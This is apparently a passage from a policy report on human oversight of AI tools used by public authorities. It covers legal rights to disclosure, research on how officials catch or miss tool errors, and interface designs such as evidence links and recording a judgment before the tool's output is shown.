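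In *Ligue des droits humains*, its 2022 judgment on air passenger data, the Court of Justice of the European Union described what such a remedy requires when an authority uses automated criteria. During the administrative procedure, the authority need not reveal the criteria or the programs that apply them. But it must enable the person to understand how they work, so that she can decide whether to go to court, for example because she suspects that the criteria discriminate.

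Once a passenger challenges a match in court, stricter disclosure requirements apply. The judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs operate. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

The judgment does not directly bind a benefits office, but its reasoning about fair proceedings should carry weight wherever an authority uses a tool's output as evidence under EU law, as in asylum cases. It also goes further than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in one respect, because the passenger can examine the actual criteria in court, not just an explanation of them.

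### What counsel could demand in the back-payment case

Suppose the agency used a tool it already had in service to refuse the supplement in late 2026, and the applicant has gone to an advice centre.

| What counsel could demand | Provision | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the agency used AI | Article 26(11) AI Act | No duty yet, and possibly none until August 2030 |
| The file, with any output stored in it | National law on access to the file | The documents, and the output unless the agency treats it as preparatory work |
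| The €2,700 and the deposits behind it | Article 15(1) and (3) GDPR | Disclosure, even if an official played a real part |
| How the tool turned her data into a refusal | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Disclosure if the decision counts as automated |
| The tool's role and what the official did with the output | Article 86 AI Act | The agency can probably refuse for now |
| A corrected income figure | Article 16 GDPR | A strong claim, but no automatic reversal of the refusal |
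| A new decision | Objection, then a court | Very likely success, because the letter proves the error |

Counsel would probably not obtain the source code, and would have no use for it. Other applicants' results would be useful, but nothing in the table gives her access to them, so she could not easily find out whether the tool had treated everyone with back pay the same way. The provider's instructions, which should describe the tool's known weaknesses, go to the agency, and the AI Act gives applicants no right to read them. A request under national freedom-of-information law might produce error rates, if the agency has measured any. Counsel also may never learn whether the official opened the employer's letter, because the log does not have to record it.

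An applicant whose own documents prove a mistake can win without knowing how the system works. An asylum seeker who disputes a dialect recognition tool's 60% score for Levantine Arabic has no such document. To challenge the score, she would need to know how often the tool confuses neighbouring dialects and how it handled her recording, and she may have to go to court to get either piece of information.

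## How often officials catch a tool's errors

In the back-payment case, it is up to the official to stop the error before the refusal goes out. Two rates describe how well an official does this across many cases. The hit rate is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that she overrides, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. An official who accepts every output scores 0% on both, while one who overrides every output scores 100% on both and so refuses supplements that the tool rightly recommended.

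A respectable overall detection rate can hide selective adherence, which means following the tool when its output fits one's own view and doubting it when it does not. Suppose a benefits tool overstates the incomes of ten citizens and ten foreigners. An official who suspects foreigners of overclaiming catches eight of the errors about citizens but only two about foreigners. Her overall detection rate is 50%, which might look tolerable for a difficult task, but she leaves eight of the ten foreigners with overstated incomes.

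Even experts accept wrong outputs in their own field. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They had the images and the training to read them, so a lack of information does not explain the result.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased tool

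Professionals can also ignore good advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 recruiters and bank staff in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Recruiters were paid more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and bank staff were paid more if the person had repaid more.

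Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three groups in a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. One group of 460 people chose without help. Another 474 people saw grades from a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" tool that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The researchers told participants which kind of tool they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

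The applicants whom the tools recommended did better on average than the ones the professionals chose:

| Group | Result of the applicants they chose | Result of the applicants the tool recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders without a tool | 109.1 points repaid | |
| Lenders with the fair tool | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lenders with the biased tool | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters without a tool | 59.1 sums solved | |
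| Recruiters with the fair tool | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recruiters with the biased tool | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without a tool, the professionals did about as well as chance, and having a tool did not improve their results. Even when the tool graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In the group without a tool, the applicant characteristics analysed explained just 3% of the variation in choices. Some participants may have clicked through the pairs, although on average participants said accuracy mattered more to them than speed.

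Participants followed the biased tool as readily as the fair one. Without a tool, they slightly favoured women, who had roughly a 54% chance of being chosen over a man with an otherwise equal profile. The fair tool removed this advantage, and the biased tool pushed choices towards men and Germans. The size of the gender effect is not entirely clear. In their summary, Gaudeul and colleagues state that the biased tool introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they describe a smaller bias against men overall, which reversed into a bias against women among male participants. Their account of nationality is more consistent, and they report that participants chose Italians less often with the biased tool.

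Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the biased tool more often when it shared their preferences, but their data support this only in part. The reversal among men looks like such selective adherence. But Italian participants shifted against Italian applicants more than German participants did, which does not fit, and people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a tool as without one.

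Participants had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the tool were no more likely to have followed it. Participants also rated the biased tool as fair as the other one, even though the researchers had explained the difference. Officials' own accounts of how a tool affects them, such as those the Home Office collected in its pilot, are therefore weak evidence.

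The researchers then interviewed thirteen of the professionals, who mostly saw themselves as representing their employer. One German banker asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviewees thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and soft qualities such as performance in an interview, but the results in the table do not support this. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

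The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people choosing between strangers based on six characteristics, but a benefits official works under different conditions. She has a file, a legal rule that settles many cases, a duty to give reasons and an applicant who can object. The participants had no documents to check a grade against, and one interviewee said a CV would have been necessary.

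What counts as an error also differs. The €2,700 is wrong under the scheme's rules. The biased tool's grades were unfair, but they were better than the fair tool's grades at predicting the outcome that earned participants money. The experiment therefore tests people's willingness to correct discrimination at their own expense more than their ability to notice mistakes. It is still relevant to public authorities, because an official whose office rewards speed or savings may face a similar conflict.

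### Civil servants, police officers and judges

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

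The participants in those two experiments were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment and answered as they thought they should. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that officials behave like the general public.

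Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their professional judgement. Officers whose judgement is usually sound have good reason to be more confident when a tool independently produces the same answer. But this added trust is a failure if their judgement rests on a stereotype, or if they stop checking facts as soon as the tool's answer matches their own.

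Judges seem fairly willing to override tools. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, judges in one trial followed 70% of the recommendations made by the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions. Other studies in the review also found frequent overrides, and one found that some judges did better than the algorithm. However, research on sentencing found that offenders' age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the advice. Race was associated with longer sentences for Black offenders, which may mean that some judges' overrides added bias instead of correcting errors.

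Few recent trials have involved serving officials, and not all of those test whether officials override the tool. The tool in the Colorado trial, for example, gave officials no recommended outcome to accept or reject.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone. Most of the experiments used AI that was not generative. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

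Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of those without it. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

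Neither figure measures how often officials catch a tool's errors. Suppose officials working alone decide 80 of 100 cases correctly, and a tool gets 90 right. An official who accepts every output also gets 90 right, ten more than she would alone, without catching any errors. A colleague who corrects five of the ten wrong outputs but also overrides nine of the 90 correct ones gets 86 right. As in the averages, her result is better than she would achieve alone and worse than the tool's, but of the two officials, only she provides any oversight.

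In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know a task well can also tell which advice to ignore. The benefits official is better than the tool at handling one-off payments if she knows the rule and opens the employer's letter. She may have much less to add to tasks like estimating the probability of fraud from hundreds of variables.

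In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI also did better when the two handled different parts of a task. For the housing supplement, the tool might extract the deposits while the official decides which count as income. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a hypothesis, because experiments with divided tasks may differ from the others in other ways. Results also varied widely between experiments, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants.

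AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the newer analysis. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent checked more, so some errors probably remain. The agents started partly from reviews of research on education, software, medicine and creative work, not public administration. The averages don't show how officials would perform on benefit or asylum files.

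### Experiments with newer tools

Two experiments from 2026 point in somewhat different directions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes an analysis of 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement matters most. The AI answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of help, which gave people direct access to the model's leading answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had right. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on the questions it had wrong, which could easily be chance, and participants adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

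The AI's help did not measurably lower people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. Many people would probably have got those questions wrong anyway. The result is still discouraging for an authority that relies on human review to stop errors, because the reviewers failed most often on exactly the cases it would send them.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, obtained better results on a task much closer to an official's work. A court gives a default judgment against someone who has not responded to a claim. Court attorneys in Los Angeles must check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%.

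One language-model tool recommends whether a case meets each requirement and cites the passages in the file it relies on. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. Where a requirement called for a long search through the documents, errors fell by up to 62%. The accuracy figures are for overall performance, so they do not show how many of the tool's mistakes the students caught.

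The results of the two experiments may differ partly because the citations gave the students something to check, and partly because of the task. A reader can tell from the file whether a creditor has filed a sworn declaration. Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative because court staff have less time and fewer resources than the students, and so might gain more from the tool. That is reasonable for overall accuracy, but court staff could have a lower hit rate, since a reader with four minutes for a case has less time to open the citations.

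People still adopt wrong answers from language models, and the average pattern is the same as with earlier tools. However, the court study suggests that reviewers can become both faster and more accurate with a tool that cites its evidence. The mammogram and recruitment experiments used tools from 2023, so their exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. Many experiments in the newer meta-analysis probably also tested weaker models than an authority could buy today, because peer-reviewed research lags behind the technology. Officials see fewer errors with a better tool and may find it harder to stay alert for them.

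### Agreement and overrides in real use

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer further violence. An officer answers a questionnaire about the case, and the system calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms for social harm, reported that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases.

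This rate of agreement does not establish automation bias without a measure of how often the system was wrong. The rules also let officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought it was too high had to leave it unchanged. Officers also fill in the questionnaire themselves, and one who is worried about a woman can express this in the answers before the system produces a level. In such cases, the officer is partly agreeing with their own assessment. Later events do not settle whether a rating was correct, because if a woman with a high rating suffers no further violence, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

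The EDPS also cites police in Durham, England, who began using a tool called HART in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed the tool when deciding between custody and rehabilitation. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but here too, frequent agreement alone cannot establish that.

Evidence from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is more informative, because researchers could identify some of the tool's errors. Staff there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the system should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score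 was wrong, even in cases where an override required a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence that experienced staff can notice errors in ordinary work, but these errors came from a fault that affected the data used to calculate the score. Staff could see much of the same data, along with what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score did not match the family's history. It would be much harder to notice that the model gave too much weight to some part of that history, because the system would then be producing the score it was designed to produce.

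In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. They calculated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation would have been 20% under the tool alone, but was 9% with staff making the decisions. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account. But the tool never decided alone, so the 20% depends on the researchers' assumptions about how it would have done so. A smaller gap also does not show that the individual overrides were right. When staff decide against an investigation, the county may never find out whether the child was in danger.

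## Displays that help officials check an output

Staff in Allegheny County could notice wrong risk scores partly because they saw much of the underlying data. Other officials depend more on what the tool displays, and some displays make errors much easier to catch than others.

### Explanation and verification

An explanation describes how the tool arrived at an output, for example "the total of the March deposits had the strongest influence on this recommendation". To verify whether the output is correct, an official needs different information, which in the back-payment case is the employer's letter. She could fully understand the explanation and still refuse the supplement, but she could hardly refuse it after reading the letter.

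Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only as far as it lets people verify the output. In 24 of the 29 earlier comparisons they list, the explanation did not allow verification. People with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so when no explanation was shown. In the other five comparisons, the explanation allowed verification, and people with AI outperformed both every time. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results had appeared, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

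Fok and Weld's argument depends on there being a correct answer that the official would recognise. This is true of the housing supplement if the official knows the rule on back pay. But nothing in a suspect's file can establish whether he will reoffend, so no display lets an officer verify that kind of risk score. They accept this limit, which affects many of the predictive tools that authorities use.

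A check can also show that an output is wrong without establishing the right answer. For example, the employer's letter disproves the €2,700 figure but does not prove that the applicant has no other income.

An explanation that doesn't help an official verify an output can still expose an error if it reveals something absurd, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because tools often go wrong for plausible reasons. With very simple tools, explaining an output is almost the same as helping the official verify it. For example, "The tool added €900 and €1,800" explains the calculation and gives the official two entries to check.

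Explanations are also useful beyond a single case. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour from justifications that help them judge a particular answer. An official who learns that the tool counts every deposit can predict that it will misjudge the next applicant with back pay, and can report the fault. Fok and Weld consider it less important for an explanation to describe the tool's process truthfully in a single decision. However, when an authority explains an automated decision under the GDPR, it must describe that process truthfully.

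Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations with source passages directly. They asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details were wrong. Each participant had either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or a language model's explanation of the answer. The published averages imply roughly these rates:

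| What participants saw | Time per answer | Hit rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an authority that measured only accuracy would have missed how many errors the explanations concealed. However, the test was somewhat harsh on explanations, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. Short passages also have limits. When the answer was a list or a summary, people with the three paragraphs seemed to do worse than people with the full article, although this difference could be due to chance.

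### Factors, confidence figures and past cases

A factor display lists the inputs that influenced the output and gives each a weight. For the housing supplement, it might show a long bar for "March deposits" and a short one for "household size". Even if the bars were accurate, the official could not learn from them that one deposit was back pay. With complex models, separate software usually estimates the weights afterwards, so the weights may also be inaccurate.

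Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested a display of this kind on 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Experts had rated each drug from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best). The clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation, 0.298 with a wrong one, and 0.262 when the wrong one came with four factors from the patient's history. The last score is significantly worse than the score without a recommendation, so the factors did not protect clinicians from bad advice. The difference between 0.298 and 0.262 could be chance, so it is uncertain whether the factors made the effect of the bad advice worse.

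A confidence figure estimates how likely an output is to be correct. In the back-payment case it could well be 99%, because the tool read and added both deposits correctly. The figure would not reflect the missing rule on back pay.

Confidence figures can affect how often people rely on an AI. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, 208 people used an AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. This helps if the tool is wrong more often when its certainty is low, which an authority can test. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which marking uncertain words made people rely less on wrong answers, but often slowed them down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the AI. Officials can use a confidence figure to help decide which files need more time, but it does not show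 them what to check in each file.

A display of similar past cases shows earlier files that resemble the new one and how they ended. For the housing applicant, it might show five people with March deposits of about €2,700, all refused. If some of them had also received back pay, those refusals were mistakes too, but they would make the new one look correct. An earlier objection that succeeded because of back pay would be much more useful, but to find it the tool would have to match cases by legal issue instead of by amount.

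Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ideas for new displays with 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, whose existing screen showed a single score from 1 to 20. They had prepared ten design concepts, including the outcomes of similar cases and a warning that a case was unusual. Staff liked concepts that gave them more understanding, more control and a way to give feedback. They were uncomfortable with comparing families to past cases and with statistical notions of uncertainty. These are opinions about sketches, so they do not establish which display would lead to better decisions. But staff had good reason to be uncomfortable with the comparisons, because another family's outcome cannot verify an allegation about the current one.

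### Counterfactuals and models simple enough to read

A counterfactual describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. "Approval without the €1,800 deposit", for example, would direct the official to the source of the error. None of the 29 comparisons listed by Fok and Weld tested counterfactuals, so they don't show whether counterfactuals help officials. Counterfactuals may be more useful to an applicant looking for grounds to object.

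Inherently interpretable models, such as a points table or a short list of rules, are simple enough for people to follow. The display can show the whole model: "Add all deposits in the month. Recommend refusal if the total is €1,200 or more." An official who knows the scheme could see that the exception for back pay is missing and that the tool will make the same error for other applicants who received back pay.

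Despite this advantage, Fok and Weld cite studies that found no significant difference in people's decisions between interpretable models and complex ones explained afterwards. An agency still has good reasons to prefer a model that people can read, because auditors can find a faulty rule more easily and the agency can accurately describe in its letters what the tool did. But it should not assume that such a model will help an official with a full queue catch more errors.

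### Highlighted text

Highlighting marks the words in a document that matter for an output, and it helps most when those words settle the question. In an example from Fok and Weld, a highlighted "born in Ulm" in a reliable source settles where Albert Einstein was born. They contrast this with a film review, where highlighted praise does not prove that the review is positive, because the critic may condemn the film in the last line. In the back-payment case, the employer's sentence about back pay is conclusive, but a highlighted "€1,800" on the bank statement only confirms that the money arrived.

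For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were mostly positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so they could not do well simply by copying it. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure. Some also saw highlighted words or, for the admission test, a written argument for the recommended answer.

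On beer reviews, the recommendation and confidence figure alone raised people's accuracy from 82% to 89%, above the AI's own 84%. With highlights added, accuracy was 88%, so they brought no benefit. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations of the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right but led them to accept more of its wrong answers. On book reviews, however, people corrected more errors with highlights. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot.

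The researchers also tried highlighting the strongest evidence for both answers. This seemed to make people less inclined to follow wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. For a benefits official, the equivalent would be to display the €1,800 deposit next to the employer's letter. That might work better than it did with reviews, because the letter shows which answer is correct.

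Highlighting can also help people read. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. These results are a reason to test highlighted transcripts against the summaries the Home Office uses for asylum interviews.

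### Making checks cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefits, rather than inevitably accepting it without thinking. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the whole task, so people had little reason to check.

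In five experiments, 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze. An AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong recommendations. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, it made people accept fewer wrong recommendations.

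Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but took a lot of work to follow, and people accepted about as many wrong answers with them as with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

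This reply to the sceptics is convincing for tasks like the maze. The explanations in these experiments always revealed the error, and recognising a wall took no expertise. The benefits tool's calculation has no visible fault, because the deposits are real and the sum is correct. A better display can help the official find the employer's letter faster, but the official still has to know why the letter matters.

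### Evidence links

An evidence link takes the official from a statement by the tool to the passage that supports it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links to web sources with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People agreed with 78% of the wrong answers that came without support, 83% of those with an explanation and 68% of those with sources. With both, they agreed with 77%, so the explanation appears to have cancelled out most of the benefit of the sources.

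*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, takes this study as evidence that features that make an answer easier to check have different effects from features that make it look more authoritative. But a link to a source can do both. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

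In *Show me the evidence*, by contrast, the evidence opened in the same window, and only three of 208 people never looked at it. The tasks differed, so the placement of the evidence may not fully explain the difference. Among people who had no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. This suggests a benefits tool should show the relevant line of the employer's letter beside the income figure, with as little commentary as possible.

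Even people who read the evidence can be misled by it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. The physicians also rated whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors but also abandoned 23 correct answers.

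When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer persuasive. Even so, the result suggests a similar risk in the back-payment case. A link from "€2,700" to the bank statement would lead to two genuine deposits that add up to that amount, and an official who followed the link to check them might become more confident in the error.

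### The Default Assistant trial

Worledge and colleagues tested a tool called the Default Assistant in a Los Angeles study of judgments against debtors who had not responded. The tool covers claims by companies that bought the debts from the original creditors.

In the audit of 188 judgments, at least three trained law students reviewed each file independently, and the majority view counted as correct. Besides the judgments that the court should have refused or reduced, 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

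For each legal requirement, the Default Assistant retrieves pages from the file and extracts quotations or tables. It then checks that these appear in the documents and writes a recommendation based on them. The reviewer sees "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a brief explanation and the quotations, each with a link to the highlighted passage on the original page. Checking the quotations before writing the recommendation makes invented ones unlikely, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or incomplete.

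The 66 law students in the trial had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. About half of them used the tool. The 6.0% gain in accuracy is relative and amounts to 5.3 percentage points, and the 25.9% saving in time is about 13 seconds per requirement. The results varied considerably across the seven requirements:

| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Accuracy of tool alone | Defects caught without and with tool |
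|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 91% and 97% of 32 |
| Balance when the original creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 79% and 86% of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 68% and 63% of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 50% and 50% of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | No defects |
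| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 61% and 94% of 18 |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, which suggests that they did more than copy it. But much of the improvement came from fewer unjustified objections. Students with the tool caught many more cases in which the creditor had requested too much, but were no better at finding breaks in the chain of ownership and slightly worse at finding unproven addresses. There were so few defects that one or two cases could account for some of these differences.

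Worledge and colleagues also examined overreliance by comparing students who had seen the tool's wrong recommendations with students who assessed the same cases without them. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but they tended to get somewhat fewer of these cases right than students without it. Wrong recommendations therefore misled some people who would probably have succeeded on their own. The numbers were small, but the tendency appeared across requirements, even though every recommendation came with citations.

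The trial compared the complete tool with no tool, so it cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. A third group that saw recommendations without citations would have helped. The students also worked from an explicit checklist, which may itself improve accuracy. The court's standard procedure has no such checklist. If time ran out, the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which could hide defects and probably affected the slower group more.

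Students are an imperfect substitute for court staff in other ways. They were new to these cases, while staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges, which might help them recognise the tool's mistakes. The students also used the tool for only one session, but staff who see it get hundreds of cases right may stop opening the links. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which should provide better evidence.

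### A link for each legal requirement

Dividing a decision into its legal requirements fits the duty to give reasons, which also runs from the facts through the interpretation of the rule to its application. A screen for the housing supplement could follow the same steps:

| Question | Correct answer | Evidence to link |
|---|---|---|
| What did the applicant receive in March? | €900 and €1,800 | Bank statement |
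| Which payments count as monthly income? | Only the €900 | Employer's letter and the rule on one-off back payments |
| Is her monthly income below €1,200? | Yes | The amounts confirmed above |

This layout shows a step that the benefits tool had skipped. To reach €2,700, the tool would have to answer the second question with "both payments", and the official would see that neither the letter nor the rule supports that answer. If the screen had only a single link from the total to the bank statement, it would never show the question of what counts as income.

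Once the official has confirmed or corrected each answer, she has most of the material for the notice, and a court could later see which step went wrong. But the reasons must reflect her own assessment. Ticking three boxes without reading them is no better than ticking one, and it may be worse, because the resulting letter would look more thorough than her review was.

The method is less suitable when the law calls for an overall judgement. Whether repaying a benefit would cause hardship, for example, depends on how someone's income, debts and health combine. In the Default Assistant, a requirement fails if any of its parts fails. A hardship tool built this way could reject someone who falls slightly short on every point but plainly deserves relief.

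### What evidence links miss

A tool can link only to documents in the file. If the applicant never sent the employer's letter, the screen might show "no evidence of one-off payments", and the official would have no passage to check. In the Los Angeles cases, missing proof counts against the creditor, who has to supply it. A benefits agency with a duty to investigate cannot treat missing proof the same way, and may have to ask the applicant what the €1,800 was.

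The evidence may also be in the file but not among the pages the tool retrieved. The Default Assistant retrieves either four or ten pages for each question, from files that average about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues rarely saw it miss relevant pages during development, but a reviewer who opens only the links would not notice when it did. A list of the documents the tool did not use could help, because an official who saw "letter from employer" on it would have a reason to open that letter.

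Summaries have the same weakness. If every sentence in an asylum summary linked to the transcript, the official could check each sentence quickly but would still not learn about the police visit described on page 41. The screen could instead mark the parts of the transcript that the summary does not cite. This would make omissions visible, but officials would still have to read those parts to judge whether they matter.

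Officials also cannot detect an incorrect reading of the law from links to facts alone. Suppose the employer had paid the €1,800 in two instalments, and the tool counted them as income because they were not "one-off". The tool could link correctly to both deposits, the letter and the text of the rule, and still be wrong about what "one-off" means. To catch the error, the official would need guidance or case law on that term, or enough legal knowledge to question the tool's interpretation.

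Legal interpretations also change. Some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay (second-hand evidence). If they adopt it, the Default Assistant will keep applying the old reading until someone rewrites its questions, and its links will still lead to genuine passages in the file.

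## Order of work, prompts and override controls

An authority can choose the order in which its officials see the tool's output and the case file. An official who sees "monthly income €2,700" before she opens the file may read the bank statement as confirmation. If she had read the statement and the employer's letter first, the figure would have surprised her. The authority can also choose how much work it takes to disagree with the tool.

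### Judgment before output

One option is for the official to record her own judgment before the tool displays its output. For the housing supplement, she would enter a monthly income of €900, and the screen would then show the tool's €2,700 beside it. Seeing the difference, she would recheck the documents. The EDPS suggests asking for a prior judgment when a task is not urgent, partly because it helps the authority detect automation bias.

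Order also matters for summaries. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on product reviews, AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when they came before customers' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Although rating a product is very different from deciding an asylum claim, an official who reads the transcript first is probably less likely to let the summary shape her view of it. But she would lose most of the time the summary could have saved.

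Recording a judgment first does not stop the tool from influencing the final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their initial assessment towards an AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its assessment), the average was 0.51, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but its stronger influence under time pressure does not reflect greater accuracy on its part.

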